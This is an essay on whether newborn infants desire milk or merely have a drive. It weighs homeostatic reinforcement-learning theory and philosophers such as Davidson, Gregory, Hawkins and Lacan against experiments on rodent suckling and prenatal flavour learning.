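For a drive to produce desires, some process must turn a bodily deficit into learning about food. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turns this idea into a mathematical theory using reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward.

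They describe the state of the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point, and so on for the others. The numbers n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

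reward = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple case, a baby has one quantity to regulate, stored energy, and her drive is the square of its distance from the set point (n = 4 and m = 2 give this). The set point is 100 and a feed adds 10. If her level is 60, her drive is 40², or 1600. The feed takes her to 70, where her drive is 30², or 900, so the reward is 700. If she starts at 90, the same feed takes her drive from 100 to 0, and the reward is only 100. If she starts at 100, the feed takes her 10 above the set point and the reward is −100, which would make the feed a punishment.

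Hunger increases the value of food because the distance is squared. If the drive were the distance itself, a feed of 10 would be worth 10 to the baby at both 60 and 90. Squaring has other consequences that match how animals behave. At level 60, a feed of 20 brings a reward of 1200, which is less than twice the 700 from a feed of 10. A guaranteed feed of 10 is therefore better than an even chance of 20 or nothing, which is worth 600 on average, so the theory predicts that a hungry animal will avoid risk. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the baby is as far from her set point for temperature as she is for energy, on the same scale, the feed that was worth 700 is worth only about 427. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger similarly suppresses other motives, such as sexual behaviour.

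They also prove that an animal that learns to collect as much of this reward as possible will keep its body as close to the set points as possible over time, provided that it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that condition, a baby whose level fell from 60 to 20 before someone fed her up to 100 would do as well as one who was fed straight away. She would lose 4800 on the way down and gain 6400 on the way up, for the same total of 1600. If later rewards are worth less, delayed feeding is worse. An animal that only repeats what has been rewarding can therefore behave as though it were aiming for a set point. This result is attractive to anyone who holds that hunger is a drive, because it explains why feeding behaviour is so well organised without supposing that a newborn has energy balance, or even milk, in mind.

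As it stands, though, the theory does not reproduce the incentive-learning experiments. In one version, the animal stores a value for each action in each bodily state. Such a rat would have to press the lever on a full stomach to discover that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Balleine's rats needed only to have eaten the pellets on a full stomach, before they had ever learned to press. In another version, the animal predicts what food an action will bring and calculates how much it would help in its present state. That rat would stop pressing as soon as it was full, whether or not it had ever eaten pellets in that state. Real rats seem to predict the food and then rely on a remembered value for it. If Butlin's desires depend on a remembered value, the formula explains how hunger makes food rewarding, but a further theory has to explain how that reward becomes a desire.

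### The first feed and the first wish

Suppose a baby comes to her first feed at level 60, with no memory of milk and no reason to expect it. Rooting brings her mouth to the nipple, a reflex starts her sucking, and the milk is worth 700 to her. This reward strengthens the movements that came just before it, so she may find the nipple faster at the next feed. She may also remember that the milk was good. Some hours later her energy has fallen again and the drive is back at 1600, but this time what she has learned can influence how she responds.

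An infant who becomes more skilful at feeding may only have acquired a stronger tendency to suck when hungry, so her improvement does not show that she desires milk. She does desire it if she has come to expect milk and moves in order to get it.

The same account makes crying easier to explain than it was for Matthen. On the drive view, an infant's first cries are an innate response to a bad bodily state. An adult responds with milk, and this reward makes her more likely to cry the next time. Eventually, she could cry because she expects milk. But minutes often pass between the cry and the feed, and this delay makes it hard to learn that one leads to the other. The sound of footsteps and the smell of her mother come sooner, and could reinforce the cry once she has learned that milk follows them. Keramati and Gutkin use this kind of learning to answer an old objection to Hull, that a light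 or a coin can become rewarding although neither reduces a drive.

Sigmund Freud described the same order of events much earlier, in *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900). A hungry baby screams and kicks, he wrote, but this does not help, because the need continues to act on her from inside. It stops only when someone feeds her and she experiences satisfaction. From then on, her memory of being fed is linked to her memory of the need. When the need returns, it produces what Freud called a wish, an impulse to bring back the perception of being fed and so recreate the first satisfaction.

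On Freud's account, therefore, the baby needs milk before she wishes for it, because she cannot wish until someone has satisfied her need. His account differs from Butlin's in what the baby wants, which for Freud is to repeat the perception of being fed. He thought that she hallucinates this perception at first, and turns to the outside world only because the hallucination leaves her hungry. He reached this view largely by reasoning back from the dreams and symptoms of adults, and it would be hard to test whether a newborn hallucinates a breast. The claim that a first satisfaction must come before the first wish is more plausible and doesn't depend on the hallucination.

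Unlike the reward formula, Freud's account also implies that a past feed can give rise to a wish only if the baby remembers what satisfied her. It isn't enough that the feed made her better at sucking. Someone who doubts that newborns can form such memories could accept everything about the drive and still deny that the first feed gives the baby a desire.

### Is food the reward, or restored energy?

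Matthen objects to Schroeder that food rewards an animal before digestion has restored its energy. This objection applies equally to a theory that defines reward as a fall in need. If a baby were rewarded only after digesting her milk, she would have slept, cried or had her nappy changed in the meantime, and might learn to repeat any of these instead of sucking.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal estimates how much the food will help from its taste and smell. Their formula for learning uses this estimate in place of the actual effect. A mouthful of milk can then be rewarding at once, because it tastes like something that will restore energy. On this theory, animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness leads them to overestimate how much it will help.

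An experiment with thirsty animals supports this separation of taste from bodily effect. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched off the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount directly to the stomach for others. Only the animals that got water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key. In related tests, the experimenters varied the proportion of water delivered by each route, and when the animals stopped depended on the total amount, not the route. So the animals learned what to do from the sensation of drinking, but stopped based on how much water had entered the body.

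Matthen is therefore right that learning does not wait for the body to recover, but this does not refute the drive theory. At a first feed, the estimate can't come from earlier meals, so it must be at least partly innate if the first mouthful is to be rewarding. Newborns' facial expressions when they taste sugar suggest an innate liking for sweetness, which could supply the innate part because breast milk is sweet. This liking is more specific than a bare drive, but it operates only once milk is in the infant's mouth, so it could make the first feed rewarding without making her look for milk.

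To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin make a further concession by adding an amount that does not depend on need to the reward for very tasty food. In the example, a feed at the set point gives the baby a reward of −100, but if its taste adds 150, the total is 50. This brings the theory close to Matthen's claim that food and sweets are rewards in their own right. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can explain eating without need by assuming that the food was tasty enough.

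None of this settles Matthen's dispute with Butlin, who can agree that food is what rewards the animal. Butlin claims that hunger changes the size of that reward and that a desire for the food comes later. Their disagreement over the word "derived" doesn't explain why Balleine's rats kept pressing when they were full. If a desire to eat made them press, that is puzzling on any definition of the word.

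A defender of Matthen could instead reply that hunger is a desire to eat, and that which foods an animal wants is a separate matter. A hungry traveller who leaves an unfamiliar fruit on the tree because he doesn't know it is edible still wants to eat. Likewise, a newly hungry rat might want to eat without yet connecting these pellets with its hunger. The comparison isn't perfect, since the rats had already eaten the pellets when full and knew that they were food. Also, if the desire to eat doesn't make a hungry rat do more of what it knows will bring food, it explains little beyond the rat's visits to the tray and its eating of what it finds there, and a drive would explain those just as well.

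### From rats to newborns

The lever experiments tested how a change in bodily state affected the value rats placed on foods they already valued, not whether rats are born with desires. Applying the results to a baby before her first feed requires a further assumption that if hunger cannot change the value of a known food without experience, it cannot create a value for an unknown one either. This assumption is reasonable, but the salt experiment is a reason to be cautious about it. Evolution may have provided for some needs in advance, and milk is the one food that every newborn mammal must have.

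The comparison does fit human development in one respect. Babies taste things before birth, but as far as anyone knows they are not hungry at the time, because the placenta feeds them continuously. In the experiments, rats that tasted a food in one bodily state did not learn from this what it would be worth to them in another. If babies learn the same way, they cannot learn from anything they swallow in the womb what milk is worth to them when they are hungry, and their first chance to learn this is the first feed.

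After that, young rats could learn quickly, sometimes needing only one drink while dehydrated to start looking for water. A two-day-old infant may have fed a dozen times or more, so even if desire has to be learned, she could already have learned it. But a rat at weaning can walk, see and feed itself, and a human newborn may need far more experience to learn as much. Tests of how children respond when a reward loses its value have involved toddlers, not newborns.

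The two views therefore differ about the first feed, but need not differ about any feed after the first few. A baby who wants milk from birth should try to get it before she has ever tasted it. A baby born with only a drive should at first root, suck and cry without aiming at anything, and begin to aim at milk once she has drunk it when hungry.

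## The view that desire needs thought, language or other people

Both of these views allow that a baby a few days old may already want milk. Other writers think this is much too early. They accept that she needs milk and that hunger makes her root, suck and cry, but they hold that she can't desire anything until she can think about it, see some point in it, or ask somebody for it. A person could accept any one of these requirements and reject the others.

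### Davidson's argument from language

For the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a desire explains an action only together with a belief. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, one of his later papers, he gives the example of writing a cheque because he wants to pay a bill and believes that the cheque will pay it. On this view, a baby who cries because she wants milk must in some way believe that crying will bring it. If newborns have no beliefs, they have no desires that could explain what they do.

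Davidson thought that newborn infants have no propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or wanting that something is so. His summary of *Rational Animals* (1982) on PhilArchive begins with the claim that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature, though the infant will probably become one if he survives. By a rational creature, Davidson means one with propositional attitudes.

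One of his reasons concerns the way a creature thinks of a thing. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, illustrates it with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner gets home. It seems natural to say that Fido believes his owner is home. But if his owner is the President of the United States, does Fido also believe that the President is home? In a person these are different beliefs, because someone can hold one and doubt the other, and we can ask which they hold. Nothing Fido does could show which belief he has. The same problem arises with a baby's desire. An experimenter could separate milk from the breast by offering it in a cup, but this wouldn't show whether the baby thinks of it as milk, as food or as the stuff that came last time.

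Davidson's next reason is that beliefs come in networks. He discusses a story that Norman Malcolm used to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Davidson replied that a creature can only have a belief about a tree if it has many other beliefs about trees, for instance that they have leaves and roots and don't fly. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but without some beliefs like these, we have no reason to say that the creature's belief is about a tree. A newborn presumably has no comparable set of beliefs about milk.

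These two arguments concern what an observer could be justified in saying, and a critic can accept them without concluding that dogs and babies have no beliefs. Perhaps their beliefs are vague, or perhaps English is a poor language for reporting them. Couto thinks that Davidson's arguments, properly read, support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. She also distinguishes whether such a creature thinks from whether it is useful to talk as if it did. A mother who says that her baby wants milk can predict that a feed will settle the baby, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the baby literally wants anything.

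A third argument, from Davidson, goes further and ties belief to communication with other people. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I am surprised, because I see that things are not as I took them to be. Davidson held that only a creature capable of this kind of surprise has beliefs, so believing anything requires the idea of a belief that might be false. He thought we get this idea from communicating with others about a world we share. Suppose a father and his daughter both look at a bottle. Each responds to the bottle and to the other's response. He says "bottle", she makes a sound, and he encourages or corrects her. Davidson called this triangulation. He argued that without the father, there would be no grounds for saying that her response is about the bottle rather than another link in the chain of causes, such as the pattern of light on her retina.

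Triangulation explains well how a child learns what words refer to, but it is less clear that a child needs it to believe anything. *Davidson on Believers* concludes that, on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's arguments, experiments can show at least one premise to be false. The premise about surprise seems the most vulnerable, because infants who cannot yet speak appear surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Davidson could say that they notice something odd in the scene without noticing that they had been wrong about it. But he would then need to explain why expecting objects to be solid is not already a simple kind of belief. He admitted that we have words for mindless nature and for adult thought, but no good way to describe what comes in between.

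### Does a child believe that milk exists?

In *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the end of his life, Wittgenstein asks whether a child believes or knows that milk exists, and whether a cat knows that a mouse exists. He doesn't answer directly. Just before this, he remarks that children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs, not that books and armchairs exist. Questions about existence, such as whether there are unicorns, come later.

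Moyal-Sharrock (2013), in *Wittgenstein's Razor*, takes Wittgenstein's point to be that a child doesn't need to know that milk exists before drinking it, just as a cat doesn't need to know that a mouse exists before chasing it. On her reading, action comes first, and thought with a definite content develops from it. A one-year-old who reaches for her mother is certain that there are other people, although she could not understand a sentence saying so.

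This supports Davidson in one way, since it would be wrong to credit a newborn with the belief that milk exists. But it also weakens his case against desire. If even adults deal with houses and chairs without first believing that they exist, the lack of such a belief doesn't make drinking a mere reflex. Wanting might also come before believing. Wittgenstein doesn't say this in his remarks about milk, but anyone who accepts those remarks needs a further argument to conclude from a child's lack of beliefs that she has no desires.

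### Seeing a point in it

Many philosophers think of desire as whatever moves us to act. The main alternative, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that to desire something is to see it as good in some way (Lauria and Deonna, *The Nature of Desire*, 2017). This requirement differs from Davidson's, since a creature might see something as good without having language. A creature might also behave as if it wanted something without seeing it as good, in which case, on this view, it would not desire it.

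Warren Quinn invented the best-known case of such a failure, which also comes up in arguments about whether machines have desires. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. He sees nothing good in the radio being on, and turning it on serves no further aim. On a purely motivational account of desire, he wants radios to be on. Quinn argued that this state neither gives him a reason to turn them on nor makes sense of his doing so. He thought we can make sense of an action only if we know what good the person saw in it.

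A newborn who roots in an empty cot resembles the man with the radios, because nothing in her behaviour suggests that she sees any point in rooting. Unlike the man, who gets nothing from the radios, she gets milk, which seems to please her. But before her first feed she has had no chance to find anything good in milk.

Quinn's case is weaker as an argument about what desire is, because his main target was the idea that a bare disposition can make an action reasonable. Someone could agree that it can't and still say that the man has a pointless desire to turn on radios. To rule this out, a philosopher has to hold that desiring to do something includes seeing some point in it.

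### Gregory: desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, argues that to desire to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if you have lost your scarf and believe that this gives you a reason to buy a new one, then you want to buy a new one. The reason need not be moral, or strong enough to outweigh competing reasons.

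In support, Gregory points out that desires respond to evidence. If he offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. If desires are beliefs about reasons, that explains why you settle what you want by looking at the reasons. He also observes that advice can change what we want even when it doesn't change how things look to us. A trailer made one film look dull to him, but he wanted to see it after friends and reviewers said it was excellent.

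Hunger looks like an obvious counterexample, because it comes over us whatever we believe and involves a feeling that no belief has. Gregory replies that "hunger" refers to two things, a feeling located mainly in the abdomen and a desire to eat. We can have the desire without the feeling, as when we want dessert or eat to be polite. Less often, we have the feeling without the desire, as someone on a religious fast might. We usually take the feeling as a reason to eat, so the two go together.

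Matthen holds that hunger is a desire to eat, so he and Gregory would disagree about the person who is fasting. Matthen would say that the person wants to eat but has a better reason not to, while Gregory thinks the person might not want to eat at all. Many people who fast would probably agree with Matthen's description, since resisting food is part of what makes a fast difficult. Gregory can accept that description of most fasts, because his view only requires that someone could fast without wanting to eat.

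A two-day-old may have the feeling, but it is hard to see how she could take it as a reason. Gregory discusses this problem for animals and adds in a footnote that it could plausibly apply to very young humans too. He offers two replies. We could be generous and say that a cat can see an action as favoured in some way with only the slightest grasp of what a reason is. Or we could be strict and say that animals have only drives, and that we speak loosely when we say they want things, just as we do when we say a car doesn't want to start. He suggests that the generous reply may suit chimpanzees better and the strict one may suit salmon better, and that for some animals in between there is no definite answer about whether they have desires. A growing infant might pass through a similar period.

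Gregory's best evidence comes from adults who can weigh up a trip or take advice about a film, but a newborn can't be reasoned out of her hunger. Gregory would conclude that her hunger isn't a desire. An opponent can equally conclude that some desires are not beliefs about reasons, and the evidence from adults doesn't show which of them is right.

### Wanting before the idea of "good"

The philosopher David Velleman objected to any account on which desire involves a judgement of value, because small children want things before they have the concept "good". Adults presumably teach them that concept by training desires they already have. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, accepts the objection but still thinks that what we desire seems good to us.

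Hawkins starts from a case of Gary Watson's, in which an exhausted mother, bathing a baby who will not stop crying, feels a momentary desire to drown it. The mother doesn't believe this would be good, and the desire horrifies her, yet something about the act briefly attracts her. So a thing can seem good to someone who doesn't believe it is. Hawkins then asks how things could seem good to a toddler, Gloria, who can hardly speak but plainly wants a great deal. She suggests that at some point early in life a child begins to feel that certain responses fit certain things, for example that it is right to go towards a particular object. This feeling is not a judgement, and the child couldn't give a reason for it, but Hawkins thinks the adult concepts of "good" and "reason" develop from it.

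Gloria's desires are still limited by what she can think about. She can want a chocolate bar, but she can't want to be a detective, because she has no idea what a detective is. Michael Tooley used this kind of restriction in arguing about which beings have a right to life. According to Hawkins, a newborn can't want even a chocolate bar, because a desire needs an object and a newborn's senses do not yet present a world of objects to pick out and attend to. Newborns can tell stimuli apart and prefer their mother's voice, but Hawkins notes that even on the most permissive accounts, infants have no concepts before three months. Until then, on her view, an infant has drives and reflexes, which we loosely call desires.

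Hawkins's criterion for desire is more promising than Gregory's because it explains how toddlers could have desires and newborns lack them, without requiring toddlers to think about reasons. But its conclusion about newborns depends on what they can perceive. If a two-day-old can pick out the breast as a thing in front of her, Hawkins loses her main reason for denying that the infant wants it. Anyone claiming that the infant does want it would still have to show that the breast seems good to her, and Hawkins offers no way to detect that feeling except through behaviour that a drive might also produce.

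### Lacan: what the cry asks for besides milk

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan traced desire to the infant's dependence on other people. In writings of the late 1950s, especially *The Signification of the Phallus*, he distinguished need, demand and desire. A need is bodily, and a particular thing such as milk can satisfy it. But a baby cannot get milk for herself, so someone else has to meet her need. An adult hears the cry, interprets it and answers it, usually with words as well as milk. As the child comes to use those words and signals, her need becomes a demand, an appeal to another person.

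For Lacan, every demand is also a demand for love. The person who brings the milk could have stayed away, so the milk becomes a sign of love as well as food. A full stomach ends the infant's need, but no amount of milk can prove that her mother loves her and will always come. Lacan described desire as what remains when we subtract the appetite for satisfaction from the demand for love. Anything an adult gives her meets only the need, so no object can satisfy desire.

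A common bedtime example makes the idea plausible. A child who asks for a glass of water, drinks a little and asks for another ten minutes later probably wants something besides water. Lacan wrote that a child whose mother answers every appeal with food, confusing feeding with love, may refuse to eat. The refusal preserves the part of the child's demand that was for love, which constant feeding was suppressing. Such a refusal is hard to explain if relief from hunger is all a child wants from a feed.

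Lacan, like Freud, worked largely from the speech of his patients, and it is hard to say what observation of infants would count against his theory. A simpler explanation of why children want more than milk is that they may be drawn to both milk and contact from the start, without either desire growing out of the other. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when only the wire one gave milk. They had no language and nobody had interpreted their cries, yet they sought something from a mother besides food.

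This shows that the surplus Lacan noticed is not by itself evidence that language produced it. It doesn't refute him, because he could call contact another need. He also disagrees with Matthen less than he seems to. Lacan would use "need" for most of what Matthen means by a desire to eat, and he reserves "desire" for something Matthen doesn't discuss.

### Where Frankfurt belongs

Harry Frankfurt does not belong in this group, because he accepted that young children have desires. He thought they lack a view about which of their desires should prevail. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates the craving and wants a different desire to move him. The other follows whichever of his desires is strongest and doesn't care which it is. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, and he counted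 all very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons too.

A wanton has desires but no stance on them, and Frankfurt thought that anyone without such a stance is not a person in the full sense and can't have free will. A baby who is both hungry and sleepy acts on the stronger desire without siding with either. Frankfurt's account therefore doesn't support the claim that very young children cannot want milk. It doesn't show that newborns can, either, because he wasn't asking when desires begin, and his phrase "very young children" need not include a baby on her first day.

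### Do these accounts ask too much?

An obvious objection is that philosophers have used their own minds as the standard for judging babies and animals. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, warns against over-intellectualising the mind in this way. She agrees with Davidson that a creature acts for reasons of its own only if its states cohere to some extent and it can make mistakes. But she denies that this requires full conceptual ability. An animal may act for reasons in one kind of situation and be unable to use the same information in any other. Hurley calls these situations islands of practical rationality.

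A one-year-old might have such an island at mealtimes. She reaches for her cup when she is thirsty, pushes it away when she has had enough, and looks for another if it is empty, but she may be unable to use what she knows about cups for any other purpose. In a two-day-old, even mistakes are hard to identify. If she sucks on a dummy, lets go and roots again, she may have found out that it wasn't what she wanted, or hunger may have set off the reflex a second time.

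Another way to require less for wanting is to deny that it is a state of mind. Hunter argues in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* that to want something is just to lack it and need it. In this sense, a dry geranium wants water, a rusty gear wants oil, and a newborn wants milk whether she is awake or asleep. This fits an old meaning of the English word, but it means that a parent who says "she wants her milk" is right only in the sense that the baby needs milk.

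In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues, against Davidson, that creatures without language can have genuine beliefs and desires. In his view, though, they can't think about their own thoughts.

His earlier work on infants, which Hawkins draws on, is more cautious. To explain infants' surprise at the solid objects, he credits them with proto-beliefs, which produce expectations and influence behaviour. He doesn't say that they have the concept of a physical object, because they can't appreciate the grounds for what they expect.

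Someone who finds Davidson too strict and Bermúdez too generous could say that creatures without language can desire things but not states of affairs. On this view, a thirsty dog can want the water in front of it but can't want there to be water in the bowl tomorrow, because that involves representing a situation and not just a thing.

It isn't obvious, though, that a desire can be for an object alone. A baby who wants milk wants to drink it, not just look at it, so her desire seems to be for a state of affairs in which she is drinking. The best answer is that a hungry baby drinks milk automatically, so she can desire the milk without having to represent drinking it. That is plausible for a baby at the breast, but less so for an older child who cries for her mother to bring a bottle from another room, since she wants something to happen.

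### A one-day-old and a one-year-old

The table applies each account to a baby on her first day and at about a year, when she may understand a few words and say one or two. Some of these writers did not discuss both ages, so some entries are inferences.

| Account | At one day | At one year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No beliefs or desires | None until she can interpret what others say, though triangulation has begun |
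| Gregory | Probably only a drive | Perhaps simple desires, if she can see an action as favoured; otherwise still drives |
| Hawkins | Drives and reflexes | Desires for things that seem good to her, without the concept "good" |
| Lacan | A need, which adults already treat as an appeal | Demand, and with it the beginnings of desire |
| Frankfurt | If she has desires, no stance on them | Desires, with no stance on them |
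| Bermúdez | Possibly desires, since she does not need language to have them | Beliefs and desires, but no thoughts about her own thoughts |
| Desires for things only | A desire for milk only if she can pick it out as a thing | Desires for things such as her cup, but not for states of affairs |

Experiments could change some of these entries. Evidence that a newborn perceives the breast as an object and pursues it would challenge Hawkins's view and give Bermúdez a reason to credit her with a desire. It would not change Davidson's answer, because he requires her to understand speech. He would have to give the same answer about the one-year-old with her cup, which is hard to believe and is a good reason to require something less than language for desire. But that reason depends on what one-year-olds do, and a one-day-old does none of these things.

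## How much of feeding and crying is there before learning

A newborn has never practised on a breast before her first feed, but she could swallow, taste and smell for months in the womb, and she may have learned something there that helps her feed. Experiments on rats show this is possible, because what a rat pup smells around the time of birth determines which nipples it will suck.

### Four meanings of "innate"

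"Not acquired by learning" is a better definition of innate than "present at birth", but it is still too broad. Suppose a pill gave people knowledge of Latin by rearranging their brains. They wouldn't have learned Latin, but their knowledge wouldn't be innate. The philosopher Richard Samuels, who defends a version of this definition, therefore adds that an innate trait must arise in the normal course of development.

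Another approach is to ask how stable a trait is. The biologist C. H. Waddington called development canalised when it reaches the same result despite differences in genes or surroundings. The philosopher André Ariew has used this idea to define innateness, and on his account a trait can be more or less innate. The difficulty is that all children also learn some things in any normal environment, such as that unsupported objects fall.

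Lastly, a trait might be innate because natural selection shaped it, but selection can also favour learning. Newly hatched ducklings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother. They evolved to follow something, but they have to learn what she looks like.

Paul Griffiths, another philosopher, argues that the everyday idea of innateness combines several of these meanings, so people who show that a trait is innate in one sense tend to assume it is innate in the others. Suckling is a good example of why this is a mistake.

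### The smell that starts the first feed

Newborn rats can't see or hear for about two weeks, so they find the nipple by smell and touch. In the 1970s Martin Teicher and Elliott Blass tested how much the smell matters. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* (Alberts and Pickler, 2012) describes how the two researchers washed the nipples and belly of anaesthetised mothers with either water or a solvent that dissolves fats. Pups readily attached to mothers washed with water, but not to any of the 12 nipples of a mother washed with the solvent. When the researchers put a distillate of the washings back on the nipples, the pups attached again. The solvent had therefore removed a smell the pups needed, rather than just leaving an unpleasant one behind.

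In their 1977 paper on the first suckling, Teicher and Blass found that the smell newborn rats respond to at their first feed comes from amniotic fluid, which the mother leaves on her nipples while giving birth. At later feeds, the pups respond to saliva that they have left there themselves. Every pup has floated in amniotic fluid before birth, so it could have learned the smell then, even though its response at the first feed looks like a clear case of innate recognition.

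Pedersen and Blass (1982), in *Prenatal and postnatal determinants of the 1st suckling episode in albino rats*, tested this by changing the smell of the amniotic fluid. *The Experience of Being Born*, a review of such work, describes the procedure. Two days before the pups were due, the experimenters opened the mother's abdomen and injected 0.2 millilitres of a lemon-scented citral solution through the wall of the womb into the amniotic fluid. They later delivered the pups by caesarean section, then kept them in a warm nest that smelled of citral and stroked them with a soft brush for an hour, much as a mother would lick them.

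Each pup then met an anaesthetised rat that had just given birth to other pups. The citral pups ignored her washed nipples but attached and sucked when the nipples smelled of citral. More surprisingly, *The Experience of Being Born* reports that they did not respond to the natural smell of an unwashed mother. Citral, which rats do not normally encounter at the nipple, had replaced the natural smell as the cue for sucking.

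Mice show this kind of learning too. Logan and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of maternal signature odors mediates the first suckling episode*, looked for a pheromone (a chemical that triggers behaviour without learning) that starts suckling in mice, and found no evidence of one. Mouse pups respond instead to their mother's own blend of smells, which they learn before they first suckle. *Do newborn rabbits learn the odor stimuli releasing nipple-search behavior?* reports different results for rabbits. Pups delivered by caesarean section attached as quickly as normally delivered ones. Pups hand-raised for five days without ever smelling a mother rabbit's nipple responded to its smell as well as normally raised pups did. Day-old rabbits could also learn to search for a nipple in response to an artificial smell, but they don't seem to need this ability in ordinary life.

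Rats, mice and rabbits all manage their first feed, but they do it in different ways, which an observer would not discover just by watching them feed. The table shows how each meaning of "innate" applies to parts of this behaviour.

| Trait | Present at birth | Not learned | Stable across normal environments | Shaped by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of sucking | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
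| A rabbit's response to the smell of the nipple | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
| A rat's response to the smell of amniotic fluid | Yes | No | Yes, since every womb contains the fluid | The readiness to learn it, but perhaps not the response to this smell |
| Hunger's control over how much milk a rat sucks | No, it appears at about two weeks | Unknown | Yes | Presumably |

The entry for sucking is only "probably" because mammals can practice the movements before birth. Human fetuses suck their thumbs and swallow amniotic fluid. This may strengthen the muscles or improve coordination, but it can't teach the fetus that sucking brings food, because no milk follows.

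### Is suckling an early form of eating?

Suckling could be an early form of the eating that older animals do, or it could be a separate system that fades as eating takes over. W. G. Hall and Christina Williams considered both possibilities in their 1983 review, *Suckling isn't feeding, or is it?* If suckling and eating are separate systems, an older child's desire for food need not have developed out of suckling.

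One reason to separate suckling from eating solid food is that they depend on different senses. Alberts and Pickler report that at weaning age, when rat pups do both, those that have lost their sense of smell will not attach to a nipple but eat solid food normally.

Hunger also seems to affect suckling differently from licking and swallowing. Older experiments found that until their second week, young rats attached to a nipple just as readily whether or not they had recently had milk. But Hall's research showed that newborn rats take in more of a liquid placed in their mouths when they are dehydrated. So adult eating and drinking may develop from this licking and swallowing, which exists alongside suckling from birth.

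Newer work on mice has strengthened the case for continuity. In the preprint *A genetically-defined population of amygdalofugal neurons promotes suckling and early postnatal growth*, Moore, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) separated day-old pups from their mother for six hours, then held them against her belly while she was anaesthetised. At any given moment, a separated pup that had not yet attached was nearly five times as likely to do so as a pup that had stayed with her. To test whether this was a response to isolation, the experimenters gave some isolated pups milk through a stomach tube and put others through the same procedure without milk. The pups that got no milk attached much faster. The direction of this difference is clear, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only ten pups.

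Moore and colleagues also measured how fast pups sucked on an artificial nipple that gave no milk. At three days old, deprived pups sucked no faster than other pups, but at six days they sucked about 20 per cent faster. So hunger affects whether a mouse pup attaches at an earlier age than it affects how fast the pup sucks. As Moore and colleagues suggest, the contrast with rats may be a real difference between the species.

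Their work on the brain, by contrast, suggests that suckling and adult eating rely on largely different cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. They labelled amygdala cells that were active when two- to three-day-old mice suckled. When the same mice ate as adults, only about 6 per cent of the labelled cells were active again. In other pups, they destroyed roughly half of a group of amygdala cells linked to suckling. At two weeks, these pups weighed 14 per cent less than their littermates. They approached their mother as quickly but were slower to attach, and they sucked 8 per cent more slowly. A similar group of pups caught up to about 95 per cent of normal weight after weaning, which suggests that the cells matter much less for later eating than for suckling.

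The evidence favours separate systems for suckling and later eating, both of which respond to the state of the body. Matthen's argument that hunger is a desire to eat drew on adults and dogs, so it may not extend to suckling if the systems are separate. But that separation also weakens the case for learned desire, because the young rats that had to learn to look for water and food were acquiring the later system, and may show little about what a pup wants at the nipple.

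### Flavours learned before birth

Researchers can't replace a human fetus's amniotic fluid with a lemon solution, but they can change its flavour through the mother's diet. In *Prenatal and Postnatal Flavor Learning by Human Infants*, Mennella, Jagnow and Beauchamp (2001) randomly assigned women to drink carrot juice in the last trimester, to drink it while breastfeeding, or to drink only water. When the 46 infants were about five months old, the researchers fed them cereal prepared with water or carrot juice. They coded the infants' facial expressions, recorded how much they ate and asked the mothers how much their babies seemed to enjoy it.

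Infants exposed to carrot in the womb or in breast milk made fewer faces of dislike at the carrot cereal. Mothers in the pregnancy group also thought their infants enjoyed the carrot version more. The random assignment makes it unlikely that these families liked carrots more to begin with. However, each group had only about 15 infants. The trial also tested them months after birth, so it can't show how they would have reacted on their first day.

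The meta-analysis *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans* found that flavours mothers ate in pregnancy, including garlic, anise and green vegetables, affected infants' responses hours, days or months after birth, though not on every measure.

In *Flavor Sensing in Utero and Emerging Discriminative Behaviors in the Human Fetus* (2022), Ustun, Reissland and colleagues coded fetal facial expressions frame by frame from ultrasound scans at 32 and 36 weeks. Before the scans, the pregnant women swallowed a capsule of carrot or kale powder. The 35 fetuses in the carrot group more often pulled up the corners of their lips and made what the researchers call a "laughter-face". The 34 in the kale group raised the upper lip, pressed the lips together or made a "cry-face" more often than either the carrot group or the 30 fetuses whose mothers took no capsule.

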